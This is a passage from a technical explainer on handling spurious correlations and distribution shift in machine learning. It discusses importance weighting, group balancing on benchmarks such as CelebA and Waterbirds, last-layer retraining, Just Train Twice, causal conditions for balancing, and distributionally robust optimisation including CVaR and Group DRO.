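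The theorems apply to networks so wide that their features barely change during training, and that are trained without early stopping. StableNet relies on learning better features, and Zhang and colleagues trained it for only 30 to 60 epochs, with a mild penalty on large parameters. Its results are therefore compatible with the theorems but give no reason to expect the same benefit from a much longer run.

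### How to keep the weights effective

*Early stopping* ends training before the effect of the sample weights has faded. In the two-group example, stopping after 100 steps leaves one coefficient at about half the size of the other. The effect then depends on both the weights and the stopping time, which the formula for importance weights doesn't determine. Kimura and Hino note that, in theory for a limited number of steps, the benefit of weighting depends on both the classifier's margin and the balance between the training and test distributions.

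*Strong regularisation* penalises large coefficients, so they stop growing before their ratio gets close to 1. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss in the example gives a final ratio of 0.50 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 0.79 for $\lambda=0.00001$. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored some of the sample weights' effect in their networks. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, presumably because it does not limit the size of the coefficients. Sample weights also kept some effect after 1,000 epochs in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output, but Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why.

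The penalty has to be large enough to interfere with fitting the training data. Zhai and colleagues proved that, for wide networks with squared loss, if the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the predictions differ from those of ordinary unpenalised training by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the experiment with six digits, a penalty of 0.1 did not change where the methods ended up, while a penalty of 10 kept them apart and the training loss above zero.

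The stopping time and the penalty are hard to choose without test data. Developers usually pick the value with the best accuracy on held-out training data, but this can select a model that relies on a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on spurious features and its test loss, so some reliance can improve predictions as long as the distribution stays the same. Wang and colleagues chose when to stop by weighted validation accuracy, which is sensible if the weights are right.

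*Heavier-tailed losses* keep the weights effective without stopping early. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin $z$ of a sample grows, so the samples closest to the boundary soon dominate. Wang and colleagues replace its tail with a power of the margin:

$$\ell(z)=\frac{1}{(z-\beta+1)^{\alpha}}\quad\text{for } z\ge\beta,$$

and keep an ordinary decreasing loss below $\beta$. They proved that gradient descent on separable data then converges to the direction that minimises $\sum_i w_i/(z_i\cdot\theta)^{\alpha}$, where $w_i$ is the weight of sample $i$ and $z_i=y_ix_i$. In the two-group example with $\alpha=1$, this means minimising $W_A/a+W_B/b$ on the circle $a^2+b^2=1$, which gives

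$$\frac{b}{a}=\Big(\frac{W_B}{W_A}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

The ratio $b/a$ is 0.48 without importance weights and 2.08 with them, and training longer changes neither value. For the patient with results of 1 and $-0.8$, the unweighted classifier predicts $+1$ and the weighted one predicts $-1$.

Because of the cube root, the weights have less influence than their size suggests. Wang and colleagues analyse two classes in a space with far more dimensions than samples, where each sample shifts the classifier in nearly its own direction. Under their theorem, if one class has ten times as many samples as the other, balancing them takes a weight of about 1,000 on the rare class instead of the usual 10. With such weights, the test error can approach zero in settings where the max-margin classifier has an error of at least one eighth.

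The experiments used images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats, and a 2% sample of CelebA whose smallest group had 33 images. Training continued after the networks classified every training image correctly. Weights made little difference with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification networks. With the heavier-tailed loss, accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy, and raising the weights to a higher power improved it further. Early stopping improved results with both losses. After extensive tuning, a rival loss that rescales the network's outputs for each class did 2% better than the heavier-tailed loss on the cats and dogs.

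The classes and groups in these experiments were known, so the basic weights were ratios of counts. But independence weights are noisy estimates, so a loss that preserves the effect of the weights will also preserve the effect of their errors.

### Pretrained networks

Most of these results concern long training, but developers now usually start from a pretrained network and adapt it briefly. Byrd and Lipton's evidence suggests that weights can still matter during brief adaptation. They adapted BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers normally adapt BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that the model judged equivalent took more than 100 epochs to settle.

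Pretraining alone does not preserve the effect of sample weights. Wang and colleagues used pretrained networks on CelebA, and weighting the cross-entropy loss still had little effect once the networks fitted all the training images. In the theory of Zhai and colleagues, the final model depends on the training samples and the starting point, but not on the weights. Pretraining can therefore help by providing a better starting point, but it would help unweighted training in the same way.

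A developer can also freeze the pretrained network and retrain only its last layer. If that layer has too few features to separate the training samples, as in the 90-feature model for Waterbirds, the weights matter again. With thousands of features and only a few hundred samples, even a single layer can fit every training sample, and the effect of the weights will fade unless the developer stops training early, regularises strongly or changes the loss.

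## Balancing known groups and classes

A developer sometimes knows which attribute a model should not rely on, such as the background of a photograph, and has recorded it for every training sample. The developer can use that knowledge to resolve cases that the training data alone cannot. In the example with two worlds, where either $A$ or $B$ later reverses, a developer who suspects $A$ can weight the samples so that $A$ is independent of the label. The best model then uses only $B$. It scores 90% if $A$ reverses and 10% if $B$ does.

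These weights depend on the label as well as the inputs. In the coloured digits, weights that make colour independent of the label change $p(y\mid x)$, and a model trained on the weighted data has to rely on shape. The developer does not need to know how often colour and label will agree in the test data. Independence weights leave $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged, so a model trained with them still uses colour.

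### Undersampling, oversampling and reweighting

CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, shows how the three standard techniques differ. The label is whether a person is blond, and the attribute is gender. The group counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021).

| Group | Training images | Kept by undersampling | Weight for equal groups | Weight for independence only |
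|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 22,880 | 1,387 | 1.78 | 0.62 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 | 29.3 | 7.34 |
| Other women | 71,629 | 1,387 | 0.57 | 1.12 |
| Other men | 66,874 | 1,387 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

In the original data, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so gender helps to predict hair colour.

*Undersampling* removes images at random from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 5,548 of the 162,770 images. *Reweighting* keeps all the images and multiplies the loss on each one by its group's weight. *Oversampling* leaves the loss unchanged but draws images with probability proportional to that weight. In one pass of 162,770 draws, the average blond man appears 29 times, while more than half of the non-blond women do not appear. After any of the three, half of the women and half of the men are blond, so gender no longer predicts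 hair colour.

The weights in the last column, $P(y)P(z)/P(y,z)$, where $z$ is the attribute, do this without making the groups equal. They make 14.9% of each gender blond and leave the overall shares of blond people and of men unchanged. The weighted data have an effective sample size of about 118,000, compared with 20,000 for equal groups. Either way, the model has only 1,387 different blond men to learn from.

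### How well simple balancing works

By 2021 researchers had developed several elaborate methods for raising worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues compared simple balancing with two of them, Just Train Twice (JTT, explained below) and Group DRO (a worst-case method covered in the next section). They used Waterbirds, CelebA and two language datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. The task in CivilComments is to recognise toxic online comments, which mention identities such as gender or religion more often than other comments do. The image models were pretrained ResNet-50 networks and the language model was BERT. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

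| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| JTT | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Class oversampling | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Class undersampling | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Group oversampling | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Group undersampling | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
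| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Balancing the groups did about as well as Group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI. Group undersampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for Group DRO.

MultiNLI is poorly suited to undersampling. Its smallest group has 1,521 sentence pairs, so cutting all six groups to that size keeps only 4.4% of the data. The misleading words appear in just 7% of the pairs, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the benefit of removing this mild correlation was too small to make up for the lost data.

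The methods marked "no" in the table still relied on group labels, because the researchers used a validation set with group labels to choose every method's settings and when to stop training. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10 points for group undersampling and by 13 to 24 points for the other methods. A developer who can get only a few group labels should therefore use them in the validation set first.

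Long training also hurt oversampling more than undersampling. Without early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters, group oversampling lost 12 points on average, while group undersampling lost only 1.5. This fits the earlier results on fading weights, because removing images can change the max-margin solution, whereas repeating them cannot.

### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing can be limited to a network's last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train a network on all the data in the ordinary way. They then replace its last layer with a logistic regression on the network's features, fitted to a small dataset with groups of equal size, which they create by undersampling the validation data. To use more of the data, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average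 the coefficients. A penalty on the coefficients' absolute size lets the regression drop irrelevant features.

Compared with ordinary training, the new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points. The method needs group labels on the validation set to fit the last layer and tune the penalty, but not on the training set.

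The size of these gains depends on the baseline. On CelebA, ordinary training scored 46.9% here and 79.7% in the tests of Idrissi and colleagues, who had tuned it with group labels. Retraining the last layer gains 41 points over the weaker baseline and 9 over the stronger one.

Retraining works because an ordinarily trained network often learns the right features but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. A network with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original images scored 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 38.4% on the original images and 94% on the grey ones.

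A new last layer cannot use a feature that the network has not learned. In another experiment, each image had a simple handwritten digit in its top half, which was the misleading feature, and a more complicated picture below, which was the correct one. When the pictures were photographs of cars or trucks and the digit matched the label in every training image, the researchers could not recover the correct feature well from the network. They could when 1% of the training images had a digit that did not match the label.

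Balancing an attribute also removes the influence of that attribute only. Retraining a network's last layer on objects with random backgrounds made the network rely much less on backgrounds, but barely helped it recognise drawings and other renditions of the same objects, where the background is not the main change.

### Why discarding data can help

Discarding 97% of CelebA can lower worst-group error, even though more data normally means lower error. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers one explanation, based on max-margin classifiers. With a single input, such a classifier puts its boundary halfway between the closest points of the two classes, so only the most extreme samples affect the boundary.

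Suppose both classes are normally distributed with variance 1, the majority class around $-4$ and the minority class around $+4$. A boundary at 0 is best for the worse-off class and gives an error of 0.003%. With 10,000 majority samples, the largest lies on average 3.85 above its class mean, at $-0.15$. With 100 minority samples, the smallest lies on average 2.51 below its mean, at 1.49. The classifier's boundary is halfway between these two samples, at about 0.67, so it misclassifies 0.043% of the minority class. Reweighting would not move this boundary, but keeping only 100 majority samples would move it to 0 on average, with the exact position depending on which samples are drawn.

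This explanation requires distributions with tails. If each class is spread evenly over a fixed interval, extra samples cannot fall outside it, and Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding data then does not reliably help. When the classes are equal in size but the groups within them are not, the extra samples tilt the boundary towards the misleading attribute instead of shifting it.

They also tested whether the effect requires many features. With all 2,048 features of a network trained on CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 36% to 83%. When they reduced the features to four combinations that kept about 99% of the variance, balancing still raised worst-group accuracy from 40% to 83%. So discarding data can help even when the model has few dimensions for memorising individual samples.

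Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask a more general question: how much could any method learn from the majority samples? They assume one input, equal shares of the two groups in the test data, and probabilities that change smoothly with the input. If only the groups' input distributions differ, every method's expected error exceeds the lowest possible error, in the worst case, by at least

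$$\frac{1}{200\,\big[(2-\tau)\,n_{min}+\tau\,n_{maj}\big]^{1/3}},$$

where $n_{min}$ and $n_{maj}$ are the group sizes. The number $\tau$ measures how similar the groups' inputs are, from 0 if they share no values to 1 if their distributions are identical.

The bracket is effectively the number of useful samples. With 1,000 minority and 100,000 majority samples, it is 2,000 at $\tau=0$, about 2,100 at $\tau=0.001$ and 11,900 at $\tau=0.1$. When the groups have little in common, the majority samples help very little in predicting the minority. Chatterji and colleagues prove that a simple classifier trained on undersampled data then achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. When the groups are more alike, undersampling may waste useful data. If the unequal groups are the classes, the limit depends only on $n_{min}$, however similar the inputs are. Because of the cube root, halving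 this limit takes eight times as many minority samples.

These are worst-case results, so a method that exploits further regularity in the data can do better, as Group DRO did on MultiNLI. But Chatterji and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with neural networks. They started with 2,500 images of cats and 500 of dogs and trained with reweighting and early stopping. Adding only dog images raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points, while adding only cat images made little difference and sometimes lowered it. Collecting more data therefore helps mainly when the new samples come from the rare group.

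### Balancing only the classes

A developer without group labels can still balance the classes, but this does not remove the link between label and attribute. Undersampling CelebA to 24,267 examples each of blond and non-blond people leaves a dataset in which about 65% of the women and 11% of the men are blond. The odds of being blond are 15 times as high for women as for men before and after undersampling.

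Class balancing can even make the attribute less balanced, as Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. In a medical version of their example, a quarter of patients are ill. All the ill patients and a third of the healthy ones are men, so men make up half of all patients. After balancing makes the ill and healthy groups equal in size, men make up two thirds.

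In the comparison above, class oversampling helped a little on average, while class undersampling did worse than ordinary training. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) argues that undersampling does harm when a rare group belongs to the larger class. Waterbirds has 3.31 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, and undersampling the landbirds cuts an already small group, landbirds on water, from 184 to about 56. In CelebA the only small group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so class undersampling keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In the paper's tests, class undersampling lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and was the best form of class balancing on CelebA.

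When the classes were oversampled or reweighted, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during long training, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the rare group in the smaller class because they see the same few samples so often. Well-chosen early stopping seems to prevent the collapse.

They propose a compromise in which samples are removed from the larger class until the ratio is, say, 2:1 or 3:1, and the smaller class is oversampled to make up the rest. Of the class-balancing methods, this gave the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). Tuning also needed no group labels, because selecting the balancing method and ratio by the accuracy of the worse class gave the same result as using group labels on all three datasets.

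LaBonte and colleagues also found that, with suitable class balancing, larger pretrained networks usually had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted all the training data. Without such balancing, larger networks did no better or did worse. The earlier finding that large models do worse on rare groups therefore does not apply to every pretrained network.

### Looking for the rare group in a model's mistakes

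JTT tries to find the rare groups without any group labels on the training data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, start from the observation that a model of limited complexity tends to learn an easy shortcut first and get the exceptions wrong. The algorithm is short:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a small number of passes, $T$.
2. Collect the training samples that it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
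3. Train a new model in which these samples count $\lambda$ times:

$$\min_{f}\ \lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

On the same four benchmarks, Liu and colleagues reported that JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training. This closed 75% of the gap to Group DRO but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. They tuned $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings on a validation set with group labels, and found those labels essential. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned all the methods the same way, JTT's average advantage over ordinary training shrank to 0.6 points, and class oversampling outperformed JTT. Most of JTT's reported advantage may therefore come from tuning.

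The first model's mistakes identify the rare group only if it relies on the shortcut. If it follows the background in every Waterbirds image, its errors are exactly the birds on unusual backgrounds. If it trains for too long, it may fit every sample, and then $E$ is empty and JTT becomes ordinary training. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also notes that JTT can fail if the first model overfits. If the first model relies on the stable feature instead, its errors are cases where that feature is wrong, and giving them more weight pushes the second model towards the shortcut. EIIL failed in this way on the digits whose stable feature was colour.

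Class balancing can also violate JTT's assumption that the first model does worst on the rare group early in training, which is why JTT stops that model early. With class oversampling on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was higher early in training than later. An early model's mistakes may then include fewer rare samples than JTT needs.

Wrong labels cause a further problem, because a mislabelled sample looks like an exception. Take 10,000 images in which the background matches the bird in 95% of cases, and suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of the background. A first model that predicts purely from the background then gives these results:

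| | Label is right | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird | 9,025 images, none in the error set | 475 images, all in the error set |
| Background does not match | 475 images, all in the error set | 25 images, none in the error set |

Half of the error set is mislabelled. To make the background uninformative, $\lambda$ has to be 9.5, which raises the share of wrong labels in the weighted data from 5% to 25%. JTT amplifies label noise more when unusual backgrounds are rarer. If only 1% of images had them, 84% of the error set would be mislabelled.

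Recorded group labels do not solve this problem. A landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird joins the rarest group, waterbirds on land, and group balancing gives it a large weight too. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, and 20 of them would be a large share of a group of 56. A developer who balances groups should therefore check the labels of the smallest group by hand first.

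### When balancing removes the dependence

Even with correct labels and plenty of data, making the label $Y$ independent of the attribute $Z$ does not guarantee that a model will ignore $Z$. Schrouff and colleagues work out when it does, using *causal graphs*, diagrams in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. They assume that the link between $Y$ and $Z$ may change in the test data, while the frequency of $Y$ and the distribution of the inputs given $Y$ and $Z$ stay fixed. Balancing replaces the training distribution $P$ with

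$$Q(x,y,z)=P(x,y,z)\,\frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}.$$

Let $S$ be the input features tied to the label $Y$, $V$ those tied to the attribute $Z$, and $U$ an unrecorded common cause of $Y$ and $Z$. The researchers tested four structures, three with altered handwritten digits and one with Amazon reviews. The last column gives worst-group accuracy after balancing, on test data with no link between $Y$ and $Z$.

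| Structure | Arrows besides $Y\leftarrow U\rightarrow Z$ | Same error whatever the link? | Best possible model? | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes its features | $Y\to S$, $Z\to V$ | yes | yes | 83.6% |
| Features cause the label | $S\to Y$, $Z\to V$ | yes | no | 39.9% |
| Second, unbalanced attribute $W$ | $Y\to S$, $Z\to V$, $W\to$ further features; hidden causes link $W$ to $Y$ and $Z$ | no | no | 55.5% |
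| Mixed feature $M$ | $Y\to S$, $Y\to M\leftarrow Z$ | no | no | 0.0% |

Balancing works in the first structure, which describes many recognition tasks. The kind of bird determines the shape in the picture, and the place determines the background. In the balanced data,

$$Q(y\mid s,v)\;\propto\;P(y)\,P(s\mid y)\sum_z P(v\mid z)\,P(z).$$

The sum does not contain $y$, so $V$ has no effect on the prediction. The step holds if $S is independent of $Z$ for a given label, and the remaining features are independent of both $Y$ and $S$ for a given value of $Z$. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the digit experiment, where coloured noise stood in for the background, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%.

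The second structure violates the first condition. Suppose that a review's text quality and a hidden factor $U$ both affect whether readers call it helpful, and that $U$ also affects $Z$. If a badly written review was rated helpful, $U$ probably accounts for the rating, which makes some values of $Z$ more likely. Text quality and $Z$ are therefore dependent among reviews with the same rating, even though they are independent overall. Balancing changes the mix of ratings at each value of $Z$, which makes text quality and $Z$ dependent in the data as a whole.

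This matters when a developer combines balancing with other remedies, such as the common penalty that makes the predictions independent of $Z$. The penalty preserves the information about text quality when training uses the original reviews, but removes some of that information when the reviews have been balanced. In the experiment, penalised models trained on balanced reviews were less accurate than those trained on the original ones. Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the penalty without balancing for this structure.

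In the third structure, the researchers added a green cross whose position was also correlated with the label. They balanced only the coloured noise, so the model could still use the cross.

An antibody test $M$ that is positive after either a past infection $Y$ or a vaccination $Z$ is an example of a mixed feature. Suppose infection and vaccination are independent and each has happened to half of the people, so the data are already balanced. A positive test then means a 2/3 chance of past infection, and a negative test rules it out. Every vaccinated person tests positive and gets a prediction of 2/3. Unvaccinated people get 2/3 if they have been infected and 0 otherwise, so their average prediction is 1/3. The predictions therefore depend on vaccination, even though the true infection rate is 1/2 in both groups.

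The model's accuracy is also unstable. If it predicts infection after every positive test, it is wrong about every vaccinated person who has not been infected. Its accuracy is 75% in the balanced data, but it falls to 55% if 90% of the uninfected people are vaccinated and rises to 95% if only 10% are. Further balancing of $Y$ and $Z$ cannot help, because they are already independent. The model needs another feature, such as a test that distinguishes infection from vaccination.

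The digit experiment with a mixed feature included such a feature, the digit's shape, but the balanced model still had 0.0% accuracy on one group. In its training data, one of the two noise colours appeared only when $Y$ and $Z$ were both 0, so that colour ruled out the label 1. In the test data, colour depended on $Z$ alone, which probably explains the failure. Adding a penalty that makes the predictions independent of $Z$ within each label markedly improved accuracy on the worst group, because it pushed the model towards the digit's shape.

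Developers seldom know the causal graph, but a model's response to these remedies can hint at it. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network on a balanced subset of 4,096 CelebA images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Starting from a pretrained network raised worst-group accuracy only to 72.6%, so poor features were not the whole problem. Applying the penalty to the original data reduced it to 14.6%, though they would have expected an improvement with a mixed feature. They concluded that some other attribute was probably also linked to hair colour, and suggested controlling for all the recorded attributes. Grouping by all of them soon runs into the overlap problem, because eight yes-or-no attributes and two classes already make 512 groups.

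## Training against the worst distribution in a set

Group balancing protects only against an attribute that the developer has named and recorded. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) needs less detail. The developer chooses a collection of possible test distributions, the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal Q$, and looks for the model with the smallest loss on the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\big].$$

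We can think of this as a game in which a learner picks the model $\theta$, and an adversary then picks the distribution $Q$ from $\mathcal Q$ on which that model has the highest expected loss. If $\mathcal Q$ contains only the training distribution $P$, the adversary has no choice, so DRO is ordinary training.

### How to define the set

A common choice is every distribution within a fixed *f-divergence* $\rho$ of the training distribution,

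$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big)\Big]\le\rho,$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. The ratio $dQ/dP$ is a sample weight, so the adversary can only reweight the training data, and $\rho$ limits how uneven the weights can be. For the $\chi^2$-divergence, $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, the weighted data keep an effective sample size of at least $n/(1+2\rho)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has $f(t)=t\log t$.

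A simpler limit caps each weight at $1/\alpha$, which gives *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). The set then contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training distribution.

The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn $P$ into $Q$. A set defined by it can include distributions with inputs that never occur in training. For example, reweighting the Maasstad data cannot add cardiac-surgery patients, but a Wasserstein set around the data can include distributions that contain them. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that optimization problems over Wasserstein sets have tractable forms only under restrictive conditions, and they work with f-divergences instead.

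### The weights for conditional value at risk

For a fixed model with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the adversary solves

$$\max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\ell_i\qquad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w_i\le\frac1\alpha,\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1.$$

Moving weight from a smaller loss to a larger one raises the weighted sum of losses, so the adversary gives the largest loss the maximum weight, then the next largest, until the weights add up to $n$. With five samples and $\alpha=0.4$, the maximum is 2.5, so the two worst samples get all the weight. With $\alpha=0.3$, the worst sample gets the maximum of 3.33 and the second worst gets the remaining 1.67.

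| Loss of the sample | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| $\chi^2$-divergence, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.12 | 2.89 | 1.65 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.65 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.90 |

An equivalent formula avoids the search over weights:

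$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\Big\}.$$

Only losses above the threshold $\eta$ count, and the developer can minimise over $\eta$ and the model together.

Independence weights depend only on the inputs and leave $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged. The weights in the table depend on the losses, and therefore on the outcomes and the current model. Suppose two patients have identical records, the model gives both a low risk of death, and one of them dies. Independence weights are the same for both patients, but CVaR may give all the weight to the one who died. The adversary can therefore change $p(y\mid x)$ as well as the mix of inputs, which makes DRO more cautious than a method designed for covariate shift.

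In the three-variable example, CVaR can find the same model as independence weights without measuring any dependence. The linear model's squared error is $(1-b)^2$ when $V$ agrees with $S_1S_2$ and $(1+b)^2$ when it doesn't, where $b$ is the coefficient of $V$. With 10% disagreement in training, minimising CVaR gives

$$b=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{0.2}{\alpha}\Big).$$

Ordinary training is the case $\alpha=1$ and gives $b=0.8$. The coefficient is 0.6 at $\alpha=0.5$ and zero at $\alpha=0.2$ or below. The largest independence weight in this example was 5, which is also the largest weight $\alpha=0.2$ allows.

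### What the guarantee covers

If the test distribution $Q$ lies in the set, its expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss that training minimised. Duchi and Namkoong note that the DRO solution gives the smallest bound of this kind. The bound requires no test data or stable variables, but it is guaranteed only when $Q$ is in the set.

With $\alpha=0.5$ in the three-variable example, the worst-case error is 0.64. This bound holds as long as $V$ agrees with the product in at least 80% of test cases, because the disagreeing cases then have a weight of at most 2. If agreement falls to 10%, their weight is 9 and the error is 2.32.

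Training against a larger set also takes more data. For f-divergences that grow like $t^k$, Duchi and Namkoong proved that the excess worst-case loss shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $k_*=k/(k-1)$. They also proved that no method can do better in general. For $k=2$, halving the excess takes about four times as much data. For $k=1.25$, which gives a larger set, it takes about 32 times as much, because the worst case then depends on events so rare that the sample may not contain them.

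In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on features of handwritten digits, replacing up to 10% of the images with typewritten digits without labeling which were which. With 10% typewritten digits in training, DRO lowered the error on typewritten test digits from 2.1% to 0.61%. With 0.1%, it lowered the error from 12.1% to 10.4%. With none, the error was 17.4% for ordinary training and 16.8% for DRO, and DRO did worse on the digit 6. Like any reweighting method, DRO needs at least a few typewritten digits in the training data. It raised the error on handwritten digits by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

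### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that using an f-divergence set can leave the choice of classifier unchanged when the goal is a low error rate. Each sample's loss is then 0 or 1, so the adversary can only shift weight towards the errors, and the worst-case error rate depends on the share of errors, not on where they are. For CVaR, an ordinary error rate of $\varepsilon$ becomes a worst-case rate of $\min(\varepsilon/\alpha,1)$. With $\alpha=0.2$, classifiers that err on 5% and 8% of the training distribution have worst-case error rates of 25% and 40%. The classifier with the lower error rate on the training distribution also has the lower worst-case rate, unless both worst-case rates are 100%.

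In practice, developers train classifiers with a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that in this case, with infinite data, a differentiable $f$ and a model family that contains every function, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. They also show that with finite data and a limited family, any solution that DRO reaches is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more.

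The first result assumes that the model is correctly specified, in which case weights had little to correct anyway. Under the second, DRO can still make a difference, because a steeper loss can lead to a different classifier within a limited family, as it evidently did for the typewritten digits. But the developer has no guarantee that the new classifier has a lower error rate after a shift. The objection is weaker for regression. Hu and colleagues accept that DRO can make a regression robust when training and testing use the same loss, though they warn that it becomes very sensitive to outliers.

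Their remedy is to restrict the adversary. The developer sorts the training samples into categories, and the adversary may change how common each category is but not the samples within it. Suppose one classifier errs on 2% of a majority that makes up 90% of the data and on 30% of the minority, while another errs on 6% of both. The first has the lower average error, 4.8%, so it does better against an unrestricted adversary. If the adversary can only make the minority more common, the second soon does better, because its error stays at 6% whatever the mix.

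Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using the classes as categories. On the Adult dataset, ordinary training had an error of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst allowed change in class frequencies. Unrestricted DRO did no better, with 15.4% and 30.4%. The restricted version had an ordinary error of 18.7% and a worst-case error of 19.1%. Unrestricted DRO had a higher ordinary error than ordinary training on all eight datasets.

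### Wrong labels, large sets and the missing radius

DRO amplifies wrong labels, as JTT does. If 5% of labels are wrong and the model is right about everything else, the mislabeled examples have the largest losses. With $\alpha=0.2$ they receive a quarter of the total weight, and with $\alpha=0.05$ they receive all of it. A rule that spreads the weight more evenly than CVaR reduces the problem but does not remove it.

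A large set can also make the model too cautious to be useful. In the earlier example of two worlds, where either $A$ or $B$ later reverses, a CVaR set with $\alpha=1/9$ contains both worlds. No model can do well in both, so under the logistic loss the DRO solution ignores both features and gives every case a probability of one half. Its guarantee holds, but its predictions are uninformative. Even in the three-variable example, where DRO finds a sensible model, setting $\alpha=0.2$ raises the training error from 0.36 to 1.

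The size of the set matters greatly, and the training data do not determine it. Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of $f$ and $\rho$ an important open question and offer two heuristics. One sorts the training data by outcome into five groups, holds out a fifth of each, and picks the $f$ and $\rho$ that give the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other picks them using a small extra dataset from a population that is harder than average. In a simulation, 100 such observations were enough to choose a setting that did well on a rarer and more extreme group, with little decline in average performance.

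The second heuristic seems to me better supported by evidence, but it requires data that a developer with one ordinary sample does not have. The first uses differences between training samples as a stand-in for differences between environments. That may be reasonable for next year's patients at the same hospital, but much less so for patients at a hospital that records data differently.

### Group DRO

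Group DRO applies the restricted adversary to neural networks. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of $m$ known groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture is always a single group, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g=1,\dots,m}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\mid g\big].$$

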